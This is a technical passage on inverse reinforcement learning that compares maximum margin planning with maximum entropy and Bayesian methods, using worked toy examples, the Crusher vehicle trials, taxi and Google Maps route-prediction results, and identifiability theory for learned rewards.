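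Ratliff and colleagues suggest making a corridor narrow where precision matters, for example at a gap between obstacles, and wide elsewhere. They also suggest giving an example more than one corridor if the expert thinks that two routes are equally good. This would suit a driver who alternates between A and B out of indifference, but someone would first have to ask him whether he is indifferent.

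### Discarding steps that do not fit

Learning from a person who drives the vehicle adds another source of inconsistency. The learner treats each moment of the drive as a separate example and takes the rest of the recorded drive as the driver's plan at that moment, but drivers change their plans. A driver may head into a dead end, see it a second later and turn around. The learner then treats the detour as what the driver had intended all along.

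Silver and colleagues filter such moments out. They first fit a cost function to a single drive, using a more flexible class of functions than they plan to use in the end. Then they drop the moments with far more slack than the rest, reasoning that a moment even a flexible cost function can't fit is probably a bad example. In one test they removed about 10% of a drive. The fit to the other 90% improved, as expected, and the loss on separate drives fell slightly.

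The filter can also remove correct behaviour, for instance if the driver avoided something the sensors missed. Silver and colleagues argue that the robot could not have learned from these moments anyway, and that an engineer can check them for signs of a missing feature. This check seems important, because the filtered data will fit the robot's features better than the driver's full behaviour did.

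### Clean and human demonstrations compared

To test normalisation, Silver and colleagues made demonstrations with no human error. They chose an arbitrary cost function, used a planner to find paths between random points under it, and trained LEARCH on different numbers of these paths. Performance on separate planner-made paths improved with more examples, and normalisation made little difference. When they repeated the experiment with paths that experts had drawn on overhead maps, the normalised version did significantly better.

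The contrast supports their explanation, because normalisation helped only when the demonstrations contained human error. But the experiment compares only two conditions, and human paths differ from a planner's in more ways than noise. For example, the experts may have responded to things in the image that the features did not capture. The results therefore don't show how much error the method can tolerate, or which of the faults harmed its performance.

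For driving recorded on the vehicle, normalisation again lowered the held-out loss. Corridors also helped, but very little, and the loss stayed between roughly 0.59 and 0.60 across widths up to 1.8 metres.

### Crusher in the field

LEARCH's main field trials were on Crusher, a six-wheeled vehicle. Crusher drove more than 600 km with learned overhead maps in tests that the project's sponsor monitored. The maps used both normalisation and corridors, so the trials measure the whole system, not the contribution of either remedy.

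The table gives more detail on the two earlier comparisons with hand-tuned maps, including a run with no overhead map. Engineers had also hand-tuned the onboard cost function that scored the ground.

| Site and map | Distance (km) | Speed (m/s) | Cost per km | Highest cost at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 1,675 | 23.6 |
| Site 1, hand-tuned | 6.49 | 2.38 | 2,216 | 264.5 |
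| Site 2, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 2,985 | 100.2 |
| Site 2, hand-tuned | 5.81 | 2.23 | 3,652 | 517.9 |
| Site 2, no map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 4,312 | 224.9 |

The learned maps reduced the cost per kilometre by 24% at the first site and 18% at the second. The difference in the worst ground crossed was much larger. At the second site, Crusher crossed a worse spot with the hand-tuned map than with no map, although the ground was better on average. Silver and colleagues treated each stretch between waypoints as an independent trial and found the improvement in cost significant at the 5% level and in speed at the 10% level. Stretches of the same course on the same day are hardly independent, so the evidence is probably weaker than these levels indicate.

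Learned maps also saved work. Preparing a site by hand took one to two days, while drawing example paths took one to two hours. In a timed comparison on 2 square kilometres, an expert spent 60 minutes classifying terrain and tuning costs, compared with 12 minutes drawing paths. The learned map had a held-out loss of 0.43, against 0.56 for the hand-tuned one. When LEARCH was given only the expert's terrain classes, its loss was 0.52, so most of the gain came from using the raw features.

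A later trial tested cost functions for Crusher's own sensors, with about 3 km of driving by three operators as training data. The hand-tuned function used for comparison had taken engineers more than three years and several hundred recorded changes.

These trials involved another kind of unachievable demonstration. Crusher has a global planner, which can turn on the spot, and a local planner, which respects the vehicle's turning limits but considers only a few short manoeuvres at a time. The local planner often cannot reproduce a person's path in a single planning cycle under any cost function. Silver and colleagues therefore tried replacing each demonstration with the manoeuvre that best fitted it. To find it, they first learned a cost function for the global planner, then used that function to score the local planner's available manoeuvres. Each of the four systems drove 295 stretches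 between waypoints, for a total of over 150 km.

| Cost function | Speed command (m/s) | Direction changes per metre | Motor current (A) | Safety stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | 3.24 | 0.107 | 7.53 | 0.027 |
| Learned for global planner | 3.34 | 0.081 | 7.11 | 0.054 |
| Learned for local planner | 3.28 | 0.100 | 7.35 | 0.034 |
| Local planner, examples replaced | 3.39 | 0.082 | 7.02 | 0.030 |

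Costs learned for the global planner made Crusher too aggressive, and the rate of safety stops doubled. The global planner can swerve around an obstacle at no extra cost, so the obstacle did not need a very high cost during training. The local planner, however, needs a higher obstacle cost to start a wide turn.

With the function learned from the replaced examples, Crusher drove faster and backed up less than with the hand-tuned function, and the difference in safety stops was not significant. If the rates are per stretch, they amount to about eight stops with the hand-tuned function and nine with the learned one, too few to show that the two were equally safe.

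### Mistakes the demonstrator makes every time

None of these remedies addresses a consistent mistake. A corridor allows only small corrections, and the filter removes only behaviour that is inconsistent with the rest of the drive. If every operator stays far from bushes because they wrongly believe bushes hide rocks, the demonstrations are consistent, and the learner correctly infers that these operators assign a low reward to driving near bushes.

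In maximum margin planning, the harm a mistake does depends on how often the demonstrator makes it. A driver who takes a wrong turning on 40% of trips trains a robot that always turns correctly, for the same reason that it ignored route B. If the driver takes the wrong turning on 60% of trips, the robot always takes it too, with the full margin. The loss field can't correct this, because the demonstrated path has zero loss by definition. The designer can correct it only with something other than the demonstrations, such as a constraint that bushes be penalized at most twice as much as grass.

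Abbeel and Ng's procedure also copies rare mistakes. It guarantees that the learner scores about as well as the demonstrator by matching the demonstrator's feature expectations, which include the effects of accidents. On the toy road with its slip road, lane and verge, suppose the driver wants to stay in the lane but slips onto the verge on one step in ten. His feature expectations are $(1,8.1,0.9)$. If the lane is worth 1 and the verge −1, he scores 7.2, while a perfect driver would score 9. Because the learner matches his feature expectations, it also scores about 7.2.

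As with the weaving driver, the mixture also changes what the behaviour looks like. If it combines a policy that always takes the lane with one that always takes the verge, the learner spends 10% of its trips entirely on the verge, whereas the driver only slipped onto it briefly. Ziebart and colleagues point out that matching suboptimal demonstrations requires mixtures of policies. A designer who knows that the verge is bad can use Syed and Schapire's method to do better than the driver, but that knowledge doesn't come from the demonstration.

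Chance can also make a demonstration too good to match. Suppose gusts of wind put the car on the wrong strip on one step in five, but the only recorded trip has no gusts. The estimate is $(1,9,0)$, but no policy can average more than 7.2 discounted visits to the lane. The best available policy averages $(1,7.2,1.8)$, which is 2.55 away from the estimate. The procedure finds that policy because its weights favour the lane, but its stopping test fails at every tolerance below 2.55. Recording more trips would bring the estimate down to something the learner can reach, whereas more trips with the driver who slips would only measure his slips more accurately.

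Doerr and colleagues' method searches for weights that score well on any chosen measure, so the designer can add a reward for success, such as reaching the goal with little energy, to the reward for resembling the demonstration. The demonstration guides the search towards reasonable behaviour at first, and the designer then gradually reduces its influence until only the success measure is left. The robot can then drop the demonstrator's mistakes, but only if the designer can write down what counts as success, which demonstrations were supposed to make unnecessary.

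## Replacing the margin with a probability model

Maximum margin planning learns at most which route a driver usually takes, not how often he takes it. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues proposed maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which instead gives every path a probability. The learned costs then have to account for how often the driver takes each route.

### The least committed distribution

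Like Abbeel and Ng's procedure, the maximum entropy method matches the demonstrator's average feature totals. Many distributions over paths have the right averages. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. They take this rule from Jaynes (1957), and its effect is that the model prefers one path to another only as far as the feature totals require. If $\tilde f$ is the demonstrator's average, the problem is

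$$\max_p\ -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_x p(x)\,Fx=\tilde f,\quad \sum_x p(x)=1.$$

Attaching a multiplier to each constraint and setting the derivative with respect to $p(x)$ to zero gives $\log p(x)=-w\cdot Fx+\text{constant}$, where $w$ holds the multipliers for the features. These multipliers act as cost weights, so with $c$ for the resulting costs,

$$P(x)=\frac{e^{-c\cdot x}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{x'}e^{-c\cdot x'}.$$

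Two paths with the same cost are equally likely, and a path that costs 1 more is 2.7 times less likely.

On the toy road, a driver who weaves between lane and verge in a 60/40 ratio has the same feature totals as a 60/40 mixture of drivers who each stay in the lane or on the verge. Over ten-step trips, the weaving driver's paths have an entropy of 6.73 and the mixture's 0.67, so the method picks the weaving driver. This resolves the ambiguity that Ratliff and colleagues criticised in feature matching and gives a single policy instead of a mixture. But the method would pick the weaving driver even if the real driver never weaved. It defaults to high entropy when information is missing, and only another feature, such as the number of lane changes, could correct the choice here.

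### The likelihood and its gradient

Solving the entropy problem gives the same weights as maximising the likelihood of the demonstrated paths. In the notation of maximum margin planning, the learner minimises

$$J(w)=\frac1N\sum_i\Big[c_i\cdot x_i+\log\sum_x e^{-c_i\cdot x}\Big].$$

The hinge bracket was $c_i\cdot x_i-\min_x(c_i-l_i)\cdot x$. Here a "soft minimum", $-\log\sum_x e^{-c_i\cdot x}$, replaces the hard one. It is close to the lowest path cost when one path is much cheaper than the rest, and falls below it when many paths are nearly as cheap. The loss field has gone. The gradient is

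$$\nabla J=\frac1N\sum_i F_i\big(x_i-E[x]\big),$$

where $E[x]$ holds the expected visitation counts under the current model. The maximum margin update had the counts of one loss-augmented plan, $x_i^*$, in the same place. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so the model's expected feature totals equal the demonstrated ones, and a robot that draws its paths from the model inherits Abbeel and Ng's guarantee. A robot that always follows the lowest-cost path does not.

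On the small map, the driver takes four cells of road instead of two of grass, and both costs again start at 1. The model gives the road route a probability of 0.12, and the gradient is $(3.52,-1.76)$, compared with $(4,-2)$ for the margin update. With a step size of 0.1, the road route's probability rises to 0.44 after one update and 0.71 after two. The margin learner stopped after two updates, but the likelihood learner never stops by itself, because if the driver took the road in every demonstration, widening the cost gap between the routes always makes the demonstrations more probable. The designer therefore has to add a penalty on the weights and choose its strength, or choose when to stop the updates early.

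### The split choices again

When the driver varies the route, the likelihood has a finite optimum. With two routes, $P(A)/P(B)=e^d$, where $d$ is B's cost minus A's, so a 60/40 split between A and B gives $d=\ln 1.5=0.405$. With three routes split 40/30/30, A's cost is $\ln(4/3)=0.288$ lower than that of each other route.

| Split | Cost advantage of A, hinge | Cost advantage of A, likelihood |
|---|---|---|
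| 51/49 | 1 | 0.040 |
| 60/40 | 1 | 0.405 |
| 99/1 | 1 | 4.595 |
| 40/30/30 | 0 | 0.288 |

A robot that plans the lowest-cost path takes route A in every row under the likelihood, including the last, where the hinge leaves a tie. In the other rows both methods choose A, and the size of the cost gap between the routes matters only when other costs are added. Suppose a left turn has a learned cost of 0.5 and route A has one extra left turn on a new map. After a 60/40 split, the hinge learner still takes A, while the likelihood learner switches to B.

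Unachievable demonstrations can still do harm. In the earlier pair, the driver chose four cells of road, each with a cost of 1, over two of grass, and elsewhere wandered over twelve cells of grass when ten would do. If each map offers only those two paths, the likelihood is highest when grass costs 1 per cell, and the robot crosses the grass on the first map, as it did with the margin. If the second map has a hundred twelve-cell paths for every ten-cell one, the likelihood is highest when grass costs 2.15 per cell, and the robot takes the road. The wandering lowers the estimated cost of grass less in that case because there are so many ways to wander. The model handles human imprecision better than the margin does, but how much better depends on how many slightly worse paths the map contains.

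### Bayesian methods and label bias

Ramachandran and Amir proposed Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning a year earlier, in 2007. The designer chooses a prior distribution over rewards, and Bayes' rule updates it to give more probability to rewards that make the demonstrations likely. If a driver took A on six of ten trips, then with a flat prior the cost gap has about a 95% chance of lying between −0.9 and 1.7, so the trips are only weak evidence that the driver prefers A. If the driver took A on 600 of 1,000 trips, the range narrows to between 0.28 and 0.53. A margin method returns the same single gap from both recordings.

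*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning as computationally challenging. The usual algorithms, including the 2007 original, PolicyWalk, draw a long chain of candidate rewards and work out how good every action is under each one. The result also depends on the prior. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Ramachandran and Amir with showing that Ng and Russell's margin program corresponds to the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. The program's $\lambda$, which the demonstration could not determine, is then the strength of that prior belief.

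Bayesian methods usually assign probabilities to single actions. The probability of an action is proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*$ is the reward from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. Ziebart and colleagues object to this with an example in which three equally good paths connect two places. Path 3 leaves at the first junction, while paths 1 and 2 share a road and divide later. The action model gives each branch of the first junction a probability of one half, so path 3 gets 50% and the others get 25% each. This problem is called label bias, and it means that a path with more forks loses probability even if it is just as good. Under the action model, the best path may not be the most probable, and the return trip along the same roads can have different probabilities. The maximum entropy model gives each of the three paths a probability of one third.

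Label bias also distorts the learned costs. If a driver uses the three paths equally, two thirds of his trips take the shared road at the first junction, and the action model assigns path 3 a cost $\ln 2=0.69$ higher than the others. But if he tosses a coin at every junction, the action model correctly assigns equal costs, and the maximum entropy model assigns path 3 a cost 0.69 lower. Which model is biased therefore depends on whether people choose whole routes or one turning at a time.

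Because the maximum entropy model counts each whole path separately, it can give too much probability to routes that overlap. If paths 1 and 2 differ by a single block, most drivers would regard them as one route, but the model gives the pair two thirds of the trips. Transport researchers know this problem from logit models, which have the same exponential form. Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026), in *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, note that such models reproduce sensible route choices poorly when the candidates overlap heavily.

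### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues compared the methods on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which they described with 22 features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and type of turn. They split the recordings into about 13,000 trips, dropped roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the remaining 7,403 trips. Each model received a trip's origin and destination and predicted the route.

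| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action model, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action model, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy matches 3.5 percentage points more of the trip distance than maximum margin planning, or about a third of a mile on a ten-mile trip. The share of trips at least 90% matched is 6.4 points higher, a difference of about 475 trips. Chance in the choice of test trips can hardly explain this second gap, which would be nearly eight times its standard error if trips were independent. They are not quite independent, because they come from 25 people in one city, but the gap is large enough that a good deal of correlation would not change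 the conclusion. The gap is also large relative to the improvements over the fastest route on the same measure, which were 3.4 points for maximum margin planning and 9.9 for maximum entropy.

The cause of the gap is harder to identify. Using the action model's costs in an ordinary lowest-cost planner had already closed two thirds of it, so most of the benefit came from fitting probabilities of some kind, and about two points came from fitting them to whole paths. The models may have differed in other ways too. Ziebart and colleagues, who designed the winning method, trained it with an optimiser that tends to keep weights small, and compared each demonstrated path only with a restricted class of reasonably good paths. They do not report which loss field or penalty they gave maximum margin planning, although both can change its answer considerably.

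A probability model allows inferences that a set of costs alone does not. For example, Ziebart and colleagues used one to estimate where a driver was heading from the first part of his route. For each possible destination, they multiplied its prior probability by the sum of $e^{-\text{cost}}$ over paths from his present position to that destination, then divided by the same sum from his starting point. Under this estimate, a driver who has gone a long way west is unlikely to be heading for an eastern destination.

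### The comparison in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* repeats the comparison with far more data and includes a method that generalises the others, receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP). RHIP models a driver who chooses at random for the first $H$ steps, favouring lower-cost routes, and then follows the lowest-cost path to the destination. When $H$ is infinite, RHIP is the maximum entropy method. When $H=1$, it uses the action model from Bayesian methods, though it fits the single most probable reward rather than a distribution over rewards. When $H=0$, the driver makes no random choices and the update is that of maximum margin planning, provided that the loss field is first built into the rewards used for planning.

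The table shows how often each method exactly matched the driver's route, for cars in nine metropolitan areas. The columns are for a linear cost function, a separate adjustable cost for every road segment, a neural network, and a neural network combined with the separate segment costs.

| Method | Linear | Per segment | Network | Network + per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin (LEARCH) | 42.4% | 48.5% | 42.4% | 46.8% |
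| Action model | 45.2% | 49.0% | 46.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 49.2% | 45.4% | 50.1% |
| RHIP | 45.5% | 49.3% | 46.3% | 50.3% |

The margin method came last in every column. It trailed maximum entropy by about 3 points in three of them but by only 0.7 with per-segment costs, which suggests that some of the gap comes from fitting noisy trips with a few shared features. With about 360,000 test trips, even a 0.7-point gap is much larger than chance would explain. Two-wheelers show the same pattern, with gaps of 1.7 to 2.7 points.

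The probabilistic methods perform almost equally well. RHIP's advantage over the next-best method was 0.23 points for cars and 0.18 for two-wheelers, with p-values of 0.051 and 0.122. The paper calls both differences significant and describes its test as conservative because all methods were tested on the same trips, but neither p-value is below the usual 5% threshold. The headline improvements of 15.9% and 24.1% over the hand-tuned baseline are relative; for cars worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. The worldwide model also gave every segment its own cost, and the table suggests that this mattered more than the choice among probabilistic methods.

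RHIP's clearer advantage is speed. With $H=10$, it gave the best routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. The researchers suggest that drivers may weigh many options nearby and use an approximation farther away. This would fit the result, but so would other explanations.

### What the switch costs

Maximum entropy needs a sum over all paths in every update. No computer can list them, but a recursion like the planner's own computes the sum. With $v=0$ at the goal, it repeats

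$$v(s)=-\log\sum_a e^{-(c(s,a)+v(s'))}$$

until the values settle, where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. An ordinary planner would take the minimum over actions instead. The probability of each action is then $e^{v(s)-c(s,a)-v(s')}$, and a forward pass that sends a unit of probability from the start through the map gives the expected visits. A* can often find one path after looking at a small part of the map, while this recursion has to cover the whole of it. In large or continuous problems, such as arms with many joints, *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the sum the main computational challenge, and methods for those settings estimate it from samples.

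The sum can also be infinite. On a large grid with four moves from each cell, there are about $4^n$ ways to make $n$ moves. If every cell costs $c$, each of these paths has weight $e^{-cn}$. When $c$ is below about $\ln 4=1.39$, the number of paths grows faster with $n$ than their weight shrinks. The Google Maps researchers saw large spikes in the training loss when rewards came close to zero, and proved that the infinite sum causes them. They managed the problem by choosing starting values, learning rates and stopping rules carefully. The margin method, the action model and RHIP with a finite horizon do not have this problem.

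To handle random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) used an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour and multiplies each path's weight by the probability of its transitions. Suppose a driver can cross a river by a bridge at a cost of 1, or by a ford that costs 0 when the water is low and 10 when it is high, with even odds. The ford's average cost is 5, but its weight is about $0.5\times1=0.5$, while the bridge's is $e^{-1}=0.37$. The model therefore predicts the ford 58% of the time, as though the driver could choose the water level as well as the route. Ziebart's maximum causal entropy method (2010) corrects this by averaging over outcomes before comparing actions, and gives the ford a probability of 2%. The two methods coincide when nothing is random, as *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes, so the simpler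 one is enough for road navigation with deterministic transitions.

A probability model also assumes a particular form of human error. In the exponential model, a difference of 1 in cost has the same effect on a trip that costs 2 as on one that costs 200, though people probably notice it less on the longer trip. The model cannot separate how strongly a driver prefers an option from how consistently he chooses it. If he is twice as consistent as the model assumes, a 60/40 split means a cost difference of 0.20 instead of 0.405. This matters when several people of different skill provide the demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) analyses a baseline that gives each person a consistency level before fitting the reward, so the designer has to know how reliable each one is.

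Maximum entropy does not always give a single answer either. *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (2023) reports that training with neural networks can converge to meaningfully different cost functions from the same data.

### Probabilities from an ordinary planner

Newer methods avoid the sum by adding random noise to the costs and calling an ordinary planner. Lahoud, Schaffernicht and Stork (2025), in *Inverse Optimization Latent Variable Models for Learning Costs Applied to Route Problems*, use the loss

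$$c\cdot x_i-E_\varepsilon\Big[\min_x\,(c+\varepsilon)\cdot x\Big],$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the noise. This is the hinge bracket with random noise where the loss field used to be. The update compares the demonstrated path with the planner's path on the noisy map, and one planner call per example is enough, because errors from individual draws average out over training. With independent normal noise of standard deviation 1 on each route's total, a 60/40 split gives a gap of 0.36. The noise also helps with overlap if it falls on road segments, since two routes that share most of their length then become cheaper or dearer together. The designer still has to choose the noise, and routes with more segments collect more of it.

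Li, Wu and Mao (2025), in *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization*, reach a similar loss by smoothing the planner. Without a loss field, the hinge bracket is zero when all the weights are zero, so a learner can minimise it without learning anything. Either adding a loss field or smoothing the planner prevents this. They recommend smoothing because the unsmoothed loss also works poorly with noisy demonstrations. Kim and colleagues also train through a shortest-path planner, with costs that vary by traveller and trip, and report that their model reproduces routes better than their baseline route-choice models.

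### When to keep the margin

The most direct recent comparison comes from language models, where there is no planning to complicate it. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, trained small models to write less toxic text, paired outputs from before and after this training, and learned a reward that scored the later output higher. With $\Delta$ for the difference between the two scores, the margin version minimised $\max(0,\,0.8-\Delta)$ and the maximum entropy version $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$. On outputs from a model with 410 million parameters, the results were mixed:

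| Measure | Margin | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| F1, accuracy in classifying outputs (higher is better) | 0.747 | 0.760 |
| AUC, accuracy in ranking outputs (higher is better) | 0.894 | 0.885 |
| STARC, distance from the true reward (lower is better) | 0.686 | 0.709 |

Replacing the hinge with a likelihood made no consistent difference in this setting. The differences are small, and Patel and colleagues tried only one margin and one noise level. The later output is always the preferred one in these pairs, so the labels contain no split choices, which are where the hinge does worst.

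*Insights from the Inverse* (2024), an earlier paper on language models, chose a margin method partly because it works with finite sets of examples, but this is a weak reason because a likelihood over a short list is just as easy to compute. There is a better case for margin methods when a planner can quickly find one good path but summing over paths is impractical, as with legged robots. Even then, adding noise to the planner's costs may work better if the demonstrators vary. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* considers margin methods highly effective when one reward is clearly better than the alternatives, which in practice requires a consistent demonstrator and features that explain the demonstrator's choices. The loss field also lets a designer require a wider margin over dangerous paths, which the basic likelihood does not allow. For recorded trips by ordinary drivers, both route comparisons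 favour a probability model, and the robot can still plan with the learned costs in the usual way.

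## What the chosen reward says about the demonstrator's aims

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) distinguish two reasons to infer a reward. An engineer who wants a robot to imitate a driver does not care whether the learned reward matches the driver's intentions, as long as the robot drives well, but someone who wants to know what the driver prefers needs the reward itself to be right. Planning over new terrain falls between these cases, because the robot's route may depend on parts of the reward that the demonstration did not determine.

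### The same demonstration in different units

On the map where the driver takes four cells of road instead of two of grass, the shortest weight vector gives costs of −0.4 per road cell and 0.2 per grass cell. If the designer counts grass in half-cells, the costs become −0.25 per road cell and 0.5 per full cell of grass. Both sets of costs reproduce the demonstration, but they can lead to different choices on a new map. If one route has three road cells and four grass cells, and another has one of each, the first set favors the longer route (−0.4 against −0.2) and the second favors the shorter one (0.25 against 1.25).

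| Units for grass | Cost of 3 road + 4 grass | Cost of 1 road + 1 grass | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cells | −0.4 | −0.2 | The longer route |
| Half-cells | 1.25 | 0.25 | The shorter route |

The driver did the same thing in both cases, but the robot's choice changes because the method picks the shortest weight vector, and that length depends on the units. Counting grass in half-cells doubles the feature, so a given weight on grass has twice the effect on the cost. The method then raises the cost of grass more and lowers the cost of road less.

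A minimum cost prevents the negative road cost, but the chosen costs still depend on the units. Suppose road has the minimum cost of 0.1 and the shortcut crosses one cell of grass and one of mud. The shortcut must then cost at least 2.4. If grass and mud are both counted in full cells, the shortest weight vector gives each a cost of 1.2 per cell. If grass is counted in half-cells instead, a full cell of grass costs 1.92 and a cell of mud costs 0.48. A robot that later has to cross either one cell of grass or three of mud will cross the grass under the first weights and the mud under the second.

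More demonstrations can reduce the effect of the designer's choice of units. Suppose the same driver, on another map, crosses two cells of grass to avoid five of road. If he is minimising cost, grass must cost between 2 and 2.5 times as much as road. With no slack and a loss of 1 per cell, the shortest weights are now 7 for road and 15 for grass, whichever units the designer uses. The loss field still determines the exact ratio of 2.14, but it can no longer move the ratio outside the range that the driver's choices allow.

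Neu and Szepesvári found a related weakness in Abbeel and Ng's guarantee. In a version of their argument, the demonstrator has feature totals of $(0.1,1)$ and the learner has $(0,1)$, so the learner is within 0.1 of the demonstrator. If the true weights are $(0.5,0.5)$, the demonstrator scores 0.55 and the learner 0.50. If they are $(0.99,0.01)$, the demonstrator scores 0.109 and the learner 0.010. The guarantee holds in both cases because it only limits the difference between the scores to 0.1, but in the second case the learner scores less than a tenth as much as the demonstrator. Whether a distance of 0.1 is small depends on how the designer's units compare with the demonstrator's unknown priorities.

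They also tested the procedure on 10 by 10 gridworlds with five random features and ten demonstrated trajectories of 100 steps. They measured how far the learned policy's action probabilities were from the demonstrator's. The max-margin version had an average error of 0.047 with the original features, 0.070 after a random linear transformation of them, and 0.247 after they added noise. Their own method, which measures each step by how much it changes the policy rather than the weights, stayed below 0.017 in all three cases. The increase from 0.047 to 0.070 means little by itself, because the max-margin errors varied widely between runs. The measure also favoured their method, which directly minimises disagreement over actions.

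### What optimal behaviour leaves open

Potential-based shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this preserves the optimal policies under any transition probabilities, as long as the discount factor $\gamma$ stays the same. A learner whose reward differs from the true one only by shaping can therefore plan correctly on a new map.

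Demonstrations usually leave more than shaping open. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what each kind of behaviour reveals when the learner has unlimited data. Suppose the demonstrator is optimal and takes every optimal action at least some of the time. The learner can then replace the true reward with any reward $R'$ for which some function $\psi$ satisfies

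$$E\big[R'(s,a,s')+\gamma\psi(s')\big]\ \le\ \psi(s)\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

with equality exactly when $a$ is an optimal action under the true reward. The function $\psi$ gives the new value of each state. Skalse and colleagues name Ng and Russell's methods and Abbeel and Ng's procedure as cases that this result covers.

The condition does not limit how much worse a suboptimal action can be than the optimal one. Suppose the toy road also has a ditch, and the driver always steers to the lane. Rewards of 1 for the lane, 0 for the verge and −100 for the ditch explain this behaviour, but so do rewards of 1 for the lane, −100 for the verge and 0 for the ditch. A planner that finds the best policy stays in the lane under either set of rewards, but one that settles for the next-best policy drives into the ditch under the second set.

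The result therefore justifies fully optimising the learned reward in the MDP where the demonstration took place, but not partially optimising it, because a policy that is nearly optimal under the learned reward may be terrible under the true one. Skalse and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies, not only which one is best.

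Recorded trips provide even less information about the driver's aims than the policy does. In states the driver never visits, the reward can take almost any value that does not make going there worthwhile. If the robot later gains an action that the driver lacked and can use it to reach such a state, the demonstration gives no reason to trust the reward there.

### What varied behaviour and a second environment add

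A demonstrator who sometimes takes worse actions reveals how much worse they are, as in the comparison of 60/40 and 99/1 splits. Skalse and colleagues prove that under either the action model of Bayesian methods or the maximum causal entropy model, the policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. Redistribution changes the rewards for arriving in particular next states but keeps the average for each state-action pair the same. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in an MDP the same way if and only if they differ only by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. So if the probability model is correct, the learned reward is safe to optimise in the original MDP, whether or not the planner finds the best policy.

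Redistributed rewards can give the wrong averages when the transition probabilities change. In the river-crossing example, the ford costs 0 at low water and 10 at high water, with an average of 5. Swapping the two costs leaves the average at 5, so a driver who minimises average cost behaves the same way. If a new dam keeps the water low 90% of the time, the ford's average cost is 1 under the true costs and 9 under the swapped ones. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities have changed, you can pick any average and find a reward that produces it and still fits the original behaviour.

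This result depends on rewards that vary with the next state. Margin methods usually attach a cost to a state or a state-action pair, so the cost can't be redistributed across next states. But a single cost of 5 for attempting the ford would also be wrong after the dam opened.

Even then, one demonstrator does not settle the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider a demonstrator who maximises reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of his action choices. For any policy $\pi$ that gives every action a positive probability, and any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward makes $\pi$ optimal with $v$ as its value function:

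$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s').$$

The learner can thus choose $v$ freely. Cao and colleagues explain this by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ numbers, but the action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. That leaves one free number per state, as *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also finds. The 2004 gridworld would have 16,384 free numbers if each cell and action had its own reward. A short feature list removes most of this freedom, but only because the designer has assumed that no other features affect the reward.

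Suppose the weaving driver steers to the lane 60% of the time from every state, with $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. If $v$ is zero everywhere, the reward is −0.51 for steering to the lane and −0.92 for steering to the verge. If $v$ is 10 in the lane and zero elsewhere, a car already in the lane gets 0.49 for steering to the lane and 9.08 for steering to the verge. Both reward functions produce the same 60/40 weaving. But if the discount factor falls to 0.8, the driver steers to the lane 60% of the time under the first reward function and only 36% under the second.

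Watching the driver at both discount factors would reveal which reward is right. Cao and colleagues prove that two sets of demonstrations under the same reward, but with different discount factors or transitions, determine the reward up to a constant if the two MDPs differ enough. The learner can also detect when no single reward fits both sets. The toy road narrowly fails the precise condition for differing enough, because the car never returns to the slip road, so adding 5 to every reward there does not change the driver's behavior at either discount factor.

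The recovered reward can also be very sensitive to errors in the data. On the toy road, the learner calculates the difference in $v$ between lane and verge by dividing the change in the log odds by the change in the discount factor. An error of 0.1 in the log odds produces an error of 1 in that difference when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.8, and an error of 10 when they are 0.90 and 0.89.

The table sets out which uses each result supports, if its assumptions hold and data are unlimited.

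| What the learner observes | What stays unknown in the reward | Same MDP | New transitions or discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| An optimal policy, with all its ties | Everything except which actions are best | Full optimisation only | No guarantee |
| A policy from a known probability model | Shaping and redistribution | Any degree of optimisation | No guarantee |
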